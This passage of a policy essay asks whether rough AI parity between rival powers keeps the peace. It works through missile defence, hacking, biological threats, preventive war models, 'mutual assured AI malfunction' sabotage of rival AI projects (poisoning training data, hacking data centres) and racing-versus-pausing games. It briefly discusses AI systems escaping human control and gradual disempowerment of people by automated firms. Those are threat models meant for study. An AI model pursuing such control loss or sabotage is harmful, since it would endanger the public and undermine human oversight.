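With an 80 per cent hit rate and two interceptors for each missile, 4 missiles out of 100 get through. If both sides build ten times as many weapons, 40 out of 1,000 get through. The defender would need four interceptors per missile to keep the number at 4 or below. So growth on both sides favours the attacker, unlike in the ground invasion. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that the defender could fill all the gaps, because its interceptors would interfere with each other.

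Better accuracy would help the defender a great deal. At a 99 per cent hit rate, two interceptors per missile would let through an average of only 0.1 missiles out of 1,000. But the formula assumes that the defender can tell which objects are warheads, and an attacker with equally good AI could use it to design convincing decoys. If each warhead came with nine such decoys, the defender would need ten times as many interceptors.

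Winter-Levy says the United States may spend around $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's long-range missiles but not Russia's. Even a perfect missile defense would leave other ways to retaliate. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, and Fearon suggests a desperate country could smuggle small bombs into its rival's cities in advance.

Missile defence also threatens peace, although defence usually supports it. A country that could reliably protect its cities could attack without fear of retaliation, so its rivals are safer if missiles keep their advantage over defences.

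### Could an attacker block the order to retaliate?

Command systems are the hardest part to judge, because both the weaknesses and the defences are secret. America's system has more than 150 components, including satellites, radars and command centres. Some countries have bunkers 700 metres underground that would survive a direct nuclear hit, so knowing where they are doesn't help an attacker much. Winter-Levy thinks hacking is the most plausible way for AI to make a difference, perhaps by delaying a response while the attacker hunts for submarines and launchers.

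An attacker would have trouble testing its plan here too. Trying it on the real network could look like the start of a war, and a simulation would be only as good as the attacker's knowledge of a very secret system. Even a successful attack on the network might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister with instructions in case a nuclear strike destroys the country. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to trigger retaliation if an attack killed its leaders.

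Fearon, Winter-Levy and Lalwani all think AI is unlikely to make a disarming strike reliable. The uncertainty is large, but it discourages an attack. If a president ordered a strike because an AI system had reportedly located every Chinese weapon, the United States could lose cities if the system was wrong.

### Does equal AI protect deterrence?

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) makes the opposite case. Pimpale argues that disarming strikes are physically possible but have been too expensive. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender can't keep up. AI that automates engineering could change this. If the leader's interceptors cost $100,000 and its rival's missiles still cost $1 million, the leader could afford tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. It could also afford satellites that use radar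 and lasers to search for submarines, and underwater drones to follow them.

The interceptor's price falls a hundredfold in this example, but Pimpale expects AI to cut military costs only about tenfold by the mid-2030s. A tenfold cut would bring the interceptor down to $1 million, the same as the missile's price. That would still be a big change, especially for a country much richer than its rival.

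The argument also depends on a large lead in AI. If both sides had equally good AI and both costs fell tenfold, the interceptor would cost $1 million and the missile $100,000, so the ratio would still be ten to one. Parity therefore removes much of the danger Pimpale describes, but not all of it, because AI might cut the cost of interceptors faster than the cost of missiles.

### How safe would this peace be?

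A country that feared for its weapons could take dangerous steps to protect them. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, suggest that the United States might let more people order a launch, so that killing the president would not prevent retaliation. More countries might build automatic systems like Perimeter. These steps make a surprise attack less attractive but an accidental or unauthorised launch more likely.

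AI could also leave less time to think. One panellist at a February 2026 roundtable, summarised in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), argued that slow human decisions can calm a crisis. Faster detection and planning would reduce that delay. The report also warns that a country might use its weapons early if it thought an attacker's AI was about to find and destroy them.

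Fear alone could cause this. Shanahan, in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, writes that a country could become less confident in its ability to retaliate if an enemy could reliably locate its submarines. In the volume with Fearon's chapter, Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about AI, whether or not they are right. Rivals at the ceiling would therefore need to know they were equal. Sarah Kreps, in another chapter, sees uncertainty about rivals' capabilities as the main source of danger and thinks very advanced AI could reduce that uncertainty. This seems plausible if each side can observe the other's AI, but much less so if the most important systems are secret.

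Nuclear deterrence also protects only what a country would risk nuclear war for. Fearon compares a conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side tends to win, and a nuclear crisis to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk. The side that cares more can win even if it is weaker. Goldstein and Salib point out that America's nuclear weapons didn't stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because Ukraine's survival wasn't vital enough to the United States. Near-equal AI powers could likewise keep fighting through smaller countries. Fearon guesses that AI would favour the defender in such wars, because attacking troops have to cross open ground under increasingly accurate fire, but the side with more weapons could still win.

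Some of the near-peers might have no nuclear weapons. A company at the capability ceiling would depend on its government for protection, and a country like Japan might depend on an ally. Having equally capable AI would not make them as able to retaliate as a nuclear-armed rival.

### Hacking between equals

Hacking is less forgiving than nuclear war in one respect, because the attacker may need only one flaw that the defender has missed. Garfinkel and Dafoe estimate how many such flaws an attacker would have. If a system has N flaws, the attacker finds A of them and the defender finds and fixes D, then on average:

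flaws the attacker can use = A × (N − D) / N

Suppose the system has 1,000 flaws and both sides are equally good at finding them. If each finds 100, the attacker can use 90. If each finds 500, the attacker can use 250. The number falls back to 90 when each finds 900, and to zero when each finds them all.

So equal skill protects the defender only when both sides are extremely close to perfect. Even if both AIs were as good as the leader in the earlier growth example was three years after the peak gap, there would probably still be at least one flaw the attacker could use.

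This assumes that the two AIs miss different flaws. If they missed exactly the same ones, the attacker would know of no flaw that the defender hadn't also found, and Garfinkel and Dafoe find that any overlap helps the defender. Rivals that reached the ceiling by copying each other would probably miss similar flaws. But in the model, a flaw is fixed once the defender finds it. In practice, the attacker can strike before somebody has written the repair and installed it on every machine, and new software brings new flaws.

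A country that can't keep hackers out could threaten to retaliate, but it has to know whom to punish. Mueller points out that covert attacks weaken this kind of deterrence. Hacking may also help peace slightly because, according to Fearon, if every military suspects that hackers are inside its systems, its leaders will be less confident that a complicated attack would work.

### Biological weapons

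Equally good AI could help one side design a disease and the other design a vaccine, but the defender would need more time. Suppose 100 people catch a new disease and the number of infections doubles every five days. After 60 days, about 400,000 people have caught it, and after 100 days, about 100 million. Even if the defender's AI designed a vaccine on the first day, the defender would still have to test it, manufacture it and deliver it to billions of people. Factories and stockpiles prepared in advance would help the defender much more than equal skill at design.

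Fearon notes that an attacker would also have difficulty making and delivering a biological weapon on a large scale, and that experts disagree about whether anyone could design an effective pandemic disease. Countries have good reasons not to use one, because the target could retaliate and the disease could infect their own people.

These reasons for restraint may not apply to a small group that wants mass death and has no territory to defend. Fearon considers this a more serious danger than a disarming nuclear strike. If everyone had AI that could design and release a deadly disease, he expects that more than one of the world's eight billion people would try. Deterrence between governments would not stop them.

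### More than two powers

The number of near-peers therefore matters as well as how equal they are. Two powers have one relationship that can go wrong, but ten powers have 45. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each pair has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance each year of going to war, perhaps because of a false alarm:

| Near-peers | Pairs | Chance of at least one war in 50 years |
|---|---|---|
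| 2 | 1 | 5% |
| 3 | 3 | 14% |
| 5 | 10 | 39% |
| 10 | 45 | 89% |

The true risk could be much lower or higher, and it would differ between pairs, since allies are unlikely to fight each other. One war could also draw in everyone else. But a level of safety that is acceptable between two powers could be far too low among ten.

Alliances can strengthen or weaken deterrence. Among three equal powers, any two can combine to attack the third with twice its strength, or to stop it from attacking. Being outnumbered matters less if a country can reliably retaliate, since it could still destroy its attackers' cities. But its weapons would have to survive a joint strike, and its rivals could pool what they knew about the location of its submarines.

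An attacker is also harder to identify when there are more powers. If only two countries could carry out a particular cyberattack, the victim would know whom to blame. With ten, it would have nine suspects, and an attacker might hope the victim would blame somebody else. The threat to retaliate would then be less convincing, even if every country could carry it out.

If the ceiling is low or inexpensive to reach, many actors besides governments could reach it. If AI at the ceiling became as easy to obtain as today's open-weight models, the most dangerous capabilities might reach millions of people. Fearon thinks the United States and China could cooperate to limit this spread, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with nuclear weapons. But he expects controls on AI to be extremely difficult because it has so many valuable civilian uses.

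### Is a lasting balance desirable?

The main attraction of a multipolar outcome is that nobody can impose their will on everyone else. A single dominant power might govern well, but if it didn't, no outsider could stop it. Fearon remarks that if AI gave its owner godlike powers, no system of accountability would be secure enough for people to trust even their own government with them. Several powers that can resist each other provide some protection against a mistake or a bad ruler in any one of them.

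A balance of power protects countries from one another, but it may not protect citizens from their own governments. Each of five equally strong governments could use AI to watch its citizens and replace disloyal soldiers and officials. The balance would prevent a world dictatorship, but each of the five countries could still be a dictatorship.

Equal powers may also find it easier to bargain. According to Pimpale, traditional arms-control treaties have worked only when they required similar sacrifices from both sides, because a clear leader has little reason to give up its advantage. Rivals at the ceiling would have no such advantage in AI to protect. They would still have to verify compliance, which is hard because military AI can look just like civilian AI. In the volume with Fearon's chapter, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose that leading countries and companies form a cartel that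 requires military systems to be recognisably different, for example through special hardware. Such a cartel would be much easier to organise with three members than with thirty.

The case against a lasting balance is that competition can push everyone towards a result nobody wants. In the same volume, Miles Brundage argues that companies already cut corners on safety because they fear falling behind, and that governments could do the same. A ceiling might relieve some of this pressure, since a developer that has reached it gains nothing from rushing to build a better model.

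Deterrence would do less to stop people from handing over control. Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021) describes a scenario in which companies automate their management because those run by people can't compete. The automated companies trade more and more with each other and eventually use up resources that people need to survive. No single company has to seize power for this to happen. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, add that governments and economies serve people partly because they depend on people's work and cooperation. If AI replaces both, that reason to serve people weakens.

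Equal AI could increase the pressure on armies to stop waiting for human approval. If two armies have identical systems, neither can gain an advantage from better AI, but either can act faster by removing the approval step. The other then has a reason to do the same. An agreement to keep people in charge could stop this, provided that each side could check whether the other's officers were making the decisions or just approving whatever the AI recommended.

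## When would a narrow or changing gap give a reason to attack?

Rivals that have settled into equality have no reason to attack sooner rather than later. Before that, one side is usually gaining on the other, and the side losing ground may expect to do better by fighting now than by waiting. An attack made for this reason is preventive, and a country can have this motive even if it is sure that its rival has no plans to attack. A pre-emptive attack comes from the fear that the other side is about to strike, which can arise even if the balance of power never changes.

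### Why a rising power can't buy peace

War harms both sides, so some peaceful deal should always leave both better off. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on LessWrong, gives the example of a country with an 80 per cent chance of beating its neighbour. Both would do better to split whatever they disagree about roughly 80–20 instead of fighting.

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) gives a commitment problem as one reason countries fight. A country that is growing stronger may sincerely promise not to use its future strength against a rival. But once it is stronger it will gain by demanding more, and no court or police force can hold it to the promise. The rival may therefore prefer to fight while it still has a good chance of winning.

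In Fearon's account, the declining country attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it doesn't fear an invasion. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, the United States worried about Iraq's future bargaining power over oil, though it did not expect to be invaded itself. War can start even when both sides agree exactly on who is stronger and on what each wants.

In Fearon's model, country A is rising and country B is declining. In each period, A demands a share of whatever is in dispute, and B either accepts or goes to war. The winner of a war gets its way in every later period. B attacks at the start if:

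δp₂ − p₁ > c_B(1 − δ)²

- p₁ is A's chance of winning a war now.
- p₂ is A's chance of winning from the next period onwards.
- c_B is what a war would cost B, on a scale where controlling everything in dispute for one period is worth 1.
- δ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much B values the next period compared with this one.

Once A is stronger, it will demand a share of p₂ + c_B(1 − δ), the most B will accept. The most A can do to keep the peace in the first period is let B have everything in that period, and the condition holds when even that is not enough.

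Suppose each period is a year, δ is 0.9, and a war would cost B one year's worth of everything in dispute. Controlling everything forever is then worth 10. If the two sides are evenly matched now, B can expect 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4 from a war. Whether that is better than peace depends on how much stronger A will be next year:

| Expected shift | p₁ | p₂ | δp₂ − p₁ | c_B(1 − δ)² | B's best peace | Does B attack? |
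|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.31 | 0.01 | 1 | Yes |
| Small | 0.5 | 0.55 | −0.005 | 0.01 | 4.15 | No |
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.05 | 0.01 | 4.6 | No |

With these numbers, B attacks if it expects A's chance of winning to rise above about 57 per cent, so a shift of only seven points is enough. Such a small shift is enough partly because the war in the example does little damage. If B would lose more from a war than ten years' worth of everything in dispute, attacking would never be worthwhile, however large the shift. The condition doesn't apply in that case, because A would have to demand more than everything. Nuclear retaliation could easily do that much damage.

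The speed of the shift matters as much as its size. If A's chance of winning rises from 50 to 90 per cent in eight yearly steps of five points, B never has a reason to attack, because A can make up for each small step with concessions. If the same rise happens in one year, B attacks. This counts against Sarah Kreps's argument, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, that reaching very advanced AI quickly might be safer if rivals can see each other's progress. She sees uncertainty as the main danger, and faster progress would shorten the period of uncertainty, but it would also make each year's shift in power larger.

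### Both sides can be in decline

Either the leader or the follower can be the declining side. While the leader is pulling away, the follower has a reason to attack before the gap widens. Once the leader nears a shared ceiling, the follower starts to catch up, and the leader has a reason to use its advantage before it disappears.

The next table shows Fearon's condition applied to both, with the same δ and the same cost of war for each side. The leader has a 52 per cent chance of winning in the first year. The other percentages depend on the ceiling and are invented for illustration.

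| Ceiling | Leader's chance in year 2 | Leader's chance from year 3 | Does the follower attack in year 1? | Does the leader attack in year 2? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low and shared | 55% | 50% | No | No |
| High and shared | 90% | 50% | Yes | Yes |
| Higher for the leader | 90% | 90% | Yes | No |
| Higher for the follower | 55% | 10% | No | Yes |

A low shared ceiling removes both motives because neither side ever expects to lose much. But a distant shared ceiling may be the worst case. In year 2 the leader can expect 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8 from a war. If it waits, it gets at most 4.6, even if the follower gives it everything that year to keep the peace. The leader attacks because it knows its advantage will expire.

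The follower can work this out in advance. If the leader were only going to make harsh demands for a year, the follower could expect up to about 4.2 from keeping the peace and 3.8 from attacking in year 1, so it would be willing to wait. But if it expects the leader to attack in year 2, waiting is worth at most 1, so it attacks first, even though the two sides would eventually have become equal. The attack is still preventive, because the follower is acting on an expected change in power and no strike is imminent.

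Fearon's model has only one shift in power, so this two-step version goes beyond it. The two-step version also assumes that every war is decisive and does little damage, which would not be true of a war between nuclear powers. Still, it shows a weakness in the ceiling argument, because the prospect of eventual equality can make the leader more dangerous in the meantime.

Unequal resources can have the same effect as unequal ceilings. If both sides will end up with equally good AI but one will have ten times as many chips, the other may still expect a permanent loss of power.

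### What matters is what each side believes

Governments would have to make these decisions without knowing where the ceiling is. Estimates of how far software alone could improve range from 6 to 16 factors of ten, so two well-informed governments could reasonably disagree. If the leader thinks its AI will soon level off but the follower thinks it is about to improve very rapidly, the follower may attack a project that the leader doesn't consider a threat.

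False beliefs can therefore cause a war or prevent one. If both sides wrongly think that the ceiling is near, neither has a reason to attack until the leader visibly pulls away. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) similarly argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that policymakers who dismiss superintelligence as science fiction may neglect its dangers, but are also less likely to start a war over it.

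A leader would find it hard to reassure a nervous rival, because a country that planned to break away would also claim that its progress was slowing down. Fearon's other main explanation for war is this kind of private information, which countries have reasons to misrepresent. AI companies, by contrast, usually overstate their progress. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist Karl Mueller advises a leading country not to oversell the military potential of its AI to an insecure rival, but notes that companies have strong incentives to do so to attract investors.

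This creates an awkward choice for people who advise governments. The newsletter Import AI, discussing a RAND study of preventive attacks, asks whether it is better to tell policymakers how powerful AI might become or mostly to keep quiet, since belief in powerful AI makes an attack more likely. Keeping quiet seems like a poor plan, because a government that learned the truth suddenly could panic. But the worry about encouraging an attack is reasonable, and it applies to claims about the ceiling too, because telling a government that its rival's AI could improve a trillionfold gives it a reason to attack.

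A leading AI developer could reassure a rival more convincingly by sharing its best model than by talking. Fearon points out that a rising country may similarly want to give away or limit some of its new strength to avoid being attacked, and that European powers used to compensate each other for territorial gains in much this way. Access to the model over the internet would not reassure a rival much, because the leader could cut it off. Handing over the model's weights would be a stronger commitment, because the leader couldn't take them back.

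### Equality doesn't remove the fear of a first strike

Fearon treats pre-emptive attack separately. Let p_f be A's chance of winning if A attacks first and p_s its chance if B does, and measure each side's costs, c_A and c_B, as shares of everything in dispute. No peaceful division is stable if:

p_f − p_s > c_A + c_B

If two equal powers each have a 70 per cent chance of winning by striking first, the left side is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. Peace is unstable if a war would cost each side 10 per cent of what is in dispute, but some stable deals exist if it would cost each side 25 per cent. This condition does not depend on either side getting stronger, so a shared ceiling can remove the preventive motive but leave the pre-emptive one.

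Fearon doubts that a first-strike advantage often causes wars by itself. The European powers had the same weapons before July 1914 and stayed at peace, and even that month their leaders did not think that someone would attack first whatever they agreed. He thinks the advantage mostly makes other disputes harder to settle, because fewer deals are safe for both sides. Powell (2006) argues that preventive and pre-emptive attacks share a basic mechanism. In both, neither side can promise not to use an advantage, whether it comes from growing stronger or from moving first.

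### Mutual assured AI malfunction

A preventive attack doesn't have to be a war. A government that fears a rival's AI project could just break it, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, think that the threat of this could keep the peace. They call the idea mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The argument goes like this:

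1. A country tries to build superintelligence before anyone else.
2. Its rivals are in danger whether it succeeds or fails. If it keeps control of the AI, it could dominate them, and if it loses control, the AI could threaten everybody.
3. The rivals would therefore rather disable the project than let it finish.
4. They have the means to do so, and the country can't reliably stop them.
5. Knowing this, no country makes an open bid for dominance.

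Rivals could attack a developer in increasingly severe ways. Spies could read its messages. Insiders or hackers could secretly corrupt its training data or its model. Rivals could openly attack a data centre's cooling or power supply, first by hacking and then with missiles. At the most severe level, they could threaten targets unrelated to AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues think defending data centres is impractical. Those above ground can't withstand hypersonic missiles. Building them deep underground would take three to five times as long and cost several hundred billion dollars, and rivals could sabotage the site during construction. Even a finished bunker would be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff.

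If MAIM worked, it would produce rough equality without a ceiling, because rivals would keep each other below whatever level of capability they feared. The attacks wouldn't need to do much damage, because a follower six months behind could draw level by delaying the leader for six months.

A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, which is easy to recognise. Under MAIM, the threat is a preventive attack on a project that hasn't hurt anyone yet, so the attacker first has to know that the project is dangerous. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a RAND researcher doubts that intelligence about a rival's progress would ever be reliable enough to justify starting a war. Hendrycks and colleagues answer that spying on most AI companies takes only one unknown flaw in Slack or an iPhone, and that rivals could demand inspections. They suggest that AI inspectors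 might eventually check a project and report only whether it broke the rules, without revealing secrets.

This reply holds up fairly well for today's companies, but a company that expected sabotage would improve its security. A software intelligence explosion would also be hard to detect from outside, because it could happen on chips that were already running. Inspections could expose military and commercial secrets, as Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe point out in the volume by Kreps and colleagues. AI inspectors might solve this, but Hendrycks and colleagues themselves call the idea speculative.

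The RAND essay also objects that there is no obvious threshold at which to attack. Nuclear weapons tests are easy to notice, but AI may take over AI research gradually, with no single step that seems to justify a war. Hendrycks and colleagues propose that countries agree in advance which projects are destabilising and which are ordinary consumer services, and make clear how they would respond. Mueller notes that a rival can safely go right up to an announced red line. A vague line might discourage the rival from getting close, but it also makes a mistake more likely.

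The most serious worry is probably that sabotage could lead to retaliation and then to war. To limit this risk, Hendrycks and colleagues want countries to rely on hacking, which they think would make missile strikes unnecessary, and to build data centres far from cities. Training runs are unpredictable even when nobody interferes, so secret sabotage could pass for an ordinary failure.

But secrecy weakens deterrence. If the victim thinks its training run failed by chance, it has no reason to stop, and the attacker would have to keep sabotaging it. Open attacks would send a clearer message but carry more risk. Mueller also suggests that attacks subtle enough to hide may not do much damage. Threatening to sabotage the attacker's AI in return may not prevent an attack, because a country that is losing the race might gladly lose its own weaker AI projects if the leader lost its projects too.

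MAIM also depends on AI development staying concentrated in a few places. The RAND essay argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, so the threat isn't credible. Hendrycks and colleagues respond that hacking could disable projects without destroying every building, and that inspections could still help if AI development becomes less centralised or needs less computing power. The point about inspections is their weakest reply, because small, scattered projects would also be much harder to find and inspect. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. MAIM might therefore work for a few years and then fail, though Hendrycks and colleagues don't intend the standoff to last for decades.

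As part of MAIM, Hendrycks and colleagues want countries to agree not to fortify their data centres, because a protected project would frighten its rivals. Some critics would do nearly the opposite. *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends making America's AI industry more resilient, so that it could survive attacks and the country would have more options whatever happened. Resilience makes an attack on the leader less worthwhile, but also makes it harder for anyone to stop the leader from pulling far ahead. Which effect matters more depends on how far the ceiling would let the leader get.

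### How likely is a preventive attack?

Specialists who have studied preventive war over AI mostly think it is unlikely. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examined three scenarios and judged the probability of war to be low in absolute terms, but gave no number. They found that war was more likely as an attempt to preserve a monopoly on human-level AI than to prevent one. The study also appeared as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, which states the finding for preventive attacks in general.

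This finding fits the worked example, where the leader has more to gain from war in year 2 than the follower has in year 1. A leader with a monopoly would also have a better chance of winning and would know what its AI could do, while a follower would have to guess. The finding usefully corrects discussions of MAIM, which are mostly about attacks by the follower. The leader could use the same hacking tools to keep its rivals from ever catching up.

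Mueller thinks that deterrence usually works, and that major wars between great powers are the easiest to deter because they are so obviously destructive. Small or deniable attacks worry him more, since they look safer and can escalate. He also thinks China might have no interest in attacking. It could let the United States build the most advanced AI first, copy it, and try to put it to better use. That strategy makes sense only if China expects that it can catch up, so believing in a shared ceiling or in easy copying would make it less likely to attack.

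Vaynman and Volpe also expect little reason for drastic action, because they think any lead will be short and nobody will be sure how large it is or how long it will last. A short lead is less reassuring if progress speeds up a great deal. Uncertainty might make a leader hesitate, but it might also make a follower assume the worst.

Fearon argues in a chapter of the same volume, written thirty years after his model, that the chance of AI producing decisive weapons or overturning the balance of power is too small to justify an attack. In the terms of his model, the threat of nuclear retaliation makes the expected shift in power smaller than it looks and the cost of war enormous. He adds that if AI could do anything the laws of physics allow, the only rational policy would be to destroy AI research everywhere, by force if necessary. He means this as a reason not to base policy on the assumption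 of unlimited powers, but a government that believed in them might conclude that it should attack.

In their October 2026 paper, Rendall and colleagues warn that a race to superintelligence carries three risks: being overtaken by a rival, provoking a war and losing control of the AI. They see good reasons to doubt that anyone would start a preventive war. Attacks might not eliminate a rival's AI programme, and it is hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed country over an activity that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and they think a country might do so again to stop a rival from gaining a decisive strategic advantage, especially if the rival's AI were evidently going through an intelligence explosion. They also worry about Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and whose status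 the two countries already dispute.

Their third risk gives countries a reason to attack regardless of the balance of power. A government that thinks its rival is about to lose control of a dangerous AI may want to stop the project even if its own AI is just as good. A shared ceiling would help only if it were low enough that an AI at the ceiling could not do much harm on its own.

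## Does a shared ceiling make racing pointless?

If a shared ceiling keeps the first developer to reach it from gaining a permanent advantage, racing loses most of its value, but not all, because even a temporary lead can bring money, security and time. Racing here means speeding up AI development to beat a rival, even if that makes it less safe. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how likely a permanent advantage is and how much danger the haste adds, and a ceiling mainly affects the first of these.

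### What arriving first is worth

A country that reaches the ceiling first may be able to make its lead permanent before its rivals catch up. Even if it can't, it may earn more and be safer from attack while the lead lasts. It could also slow down to work on safety without immediately falling behind. But racing makes a catastrophic accident on the way more likely.

Here is an example with invented numbers, each giving how much better it is to arrive first than second. A permanent prize is worth 100, temporary profits and security are worth 6, and time for safety is worth 4. Racing raises a country's chance of arriving first by 30 percentage points, from 50 to 80 per cent. It also adds 3 percentage points to the chance of an accident that would cost the country 300. If q is the chance that the first to arrive gets the permanent prize:

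gain from racing = 0.3 × (100q + 6 + 4) − 0.03 × 300 = 30q − 6

| Chance of a permanent prize (q) | Value of arriving first | Expected benefit of racing | Expected cost of accidents | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60 | 18 | 9 | +9 |
| 20% | 30 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| 5% | 15 | 4.5 | 9 | −4.5 |
| 0% | 10 | 3 | 9 | −6 |

Racing stops being worthwhile when q falls below 20 per cent. A low shared ceiling could easily reduce q that far. A high one might not, because the leader could become strong enough to dominate its rivals long before reaching it. If haste added less than 1 percentage point to the accident risk, racing would be worthwhile even with no chance of a permanent prize. So a ceiling makes racing a bad idea only if haste is also fairly dangerous.

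The calculation is the same if the rival is already racing. Matching it raises the country's chance of arriving first from 20 to 50 per cent, again a gain of 30 points, and the danger from the rival's haste exists either way. So when q is above 20 per cent, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because if both race, their chances are still even but they are in more danger than if neither did.

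Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from a similar dilemma, in which racing alone is worth 4, mutual restraint 3, mutual racing 2 and holding back alone 0. They cut the value of mutual racing to 1 because of its dangers, and the value of racing alone to 3 because the winner may not gain a decisive advantage. Racing alone is then no better than mutual restraint. By these numbers, racing is still better than holding back if the rival is certain to race, but they point out that no rival is certain to. A country that holds back makes its rival less likely to race.

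*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) describes a case in which only one country develops artificial general intelligence, but the other still benefits because it can adopt the technology once it exists. The RAND researchers conclude that countries will tend to race when the benefit of being first exceeds the risks they perceive. Otherwise they may still race, but cooperation becomes more stable. Easy copying or a low ceiling would bring the two countries' payoffs closer together.

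### How teams trade safety for speed

The example treats the danger of racing as fixed, but developers choose how careful to be, and a close rival may make them less careful. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled this choice:

1. Each of n teams has some skill at building AI, drawn at random between 0 and μ. It chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
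2. The team with the highest skill minus safety builds the first AI, and the race ends.
3. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.
4. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works. The number e, which they call enmity, runs from 0 (the team doesn't mind who wins) to 1 (losing is as bad as a disaster).

Suppose every team knows the others' skill, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. To overtake a leader with safety s, the second team has to cut its own safety to just under s − Δ, which is then roughly its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, it can expect s × (1 − e). The two are equal when:

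s = Δ / e

This is the highest level of safety the leader can choose, up to a maximum of 1, without the second team gaining by overtaking it. With a gap of 0.4 and enmity of 0.8, that level is 0.5. The second team could then win with safety of 0.1, for an expected payoff of 0.1, or let the leader win, for an expected payoff of 0.5 × 0.2, which is also 0.1.

If the gap halves to 0.2 and enmity stays at 0.8, the leader's safety falls to 0.25 and the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 75 per cent. A closer race is therefore more dangerous if the stakes stay the same. But a shared ceiling could also lower the stakes, because losing matters less to a team that can catch up later. If enmity also fell to 0.2, the leader could take every precaution. The dangerous case is two close rivals who both believe that the winner takes everything, and a ceiling would not prevent this if neither rival believed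 in it.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that information can increase the danger. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when μ is 1, which means that the most skilled team possible could just match a completely unskilled team that took no precautions:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any team's skill | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
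| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

This is in tension with Sarah Kreps's view that rivals are safer when they can see each other's progress. Kreps was concerned with war and this model is about accidents, so openness could make war less likely but accidents more likely.

The percentages mean little, because they depend on how much speed a team can gain by skipping precautions, which nobody has measured. A bigger problem for the ceiling argument is that the race in the model ends with the first AI. Nobody can catch up afterwards, so any benefit from catching up has to be represented by a lower value of e.

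An experiment suggests that being behind can be dangerous too. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players repeatedly chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. The player who was further ahead at the end won 100 units of the experiment's currency, but a winner who had often chosen unsafe development risked a setback. Falling behind made players more likely to choose the unsafe option. The payoffs in every round also favoured it, with each player earning 2 units if both were unsafe and only 1 if both were safe. Unlike an AI catastrophe, which could hurt everyone, the setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk.

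### When could two countries pause together?

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, examine a choice between racing to superintelligence and pausing to make it safe. Their game has two countries, a frontrunner and a laggard, which choose at the same time. If a country that raced wins, there is a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. If a country that paused wins, there is no such risk. The payoffs are:

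- 1 for winning safely.
- 1 − W if the rival wins safely. W is the winner's advantage, which runs from 0 (losing is as good as winning) to 1 (the winner takes everything).
- −C for both countries if there is a catastrophe. C can be larger than 1, so a catastrophe can be much worse than losing.

Take two equal countries, with W at 1 and the paper's lower setting for uncertainty. If both pause, each wins half the time and expects 0.5. If one breaks the pause, its chance of winning rises to about 82 per cent, but its victory has a 15 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. It then expects 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C). This is less than 0.5 if C is above about 1.6, so neither country would want to break the pause.

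For other values of W, the formulas in the paper's appendix give two thresholds for equal countries:

| Winner's advantage (W) | A mutual pause is stable if C is at least | Each country pauses even if the other races if C is at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 2.0 |

Below the first threshold, both countries race. Between the two thresholds, each pauses only if it expects the other to. A ceiling that reduced W from 1 to 0.3 would make a mutual pause stable however mild the catastrophe, because even a small risk of spoiling a safe outcome would outweigh the benefit of winning. Countries might still need to trust each other to pause, but they would no longer have a reason to cheat on a mutual pause.

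Greater uncertainty also helps, because racing then makes less difference to who wins. When W is 1, doubling the uncertainty lowers the first threshold from 1.6 to 0.8.

Equality has a more mixed effect here than in Armstrong and colleagues' model. Suppose the frontrunner is far enough ahead to win 88 per cent of the time when both countries make the same choice. With W at 1, the frontrunner would pause at fairly low values of C. The laggard would keep racing unless C was at least about 3.6, because it would probably lose the race anyway and so has little to lose. Two equal countries can sustain a pause even if a catastrophe would be less than half as bad as that, provided they trust each other.

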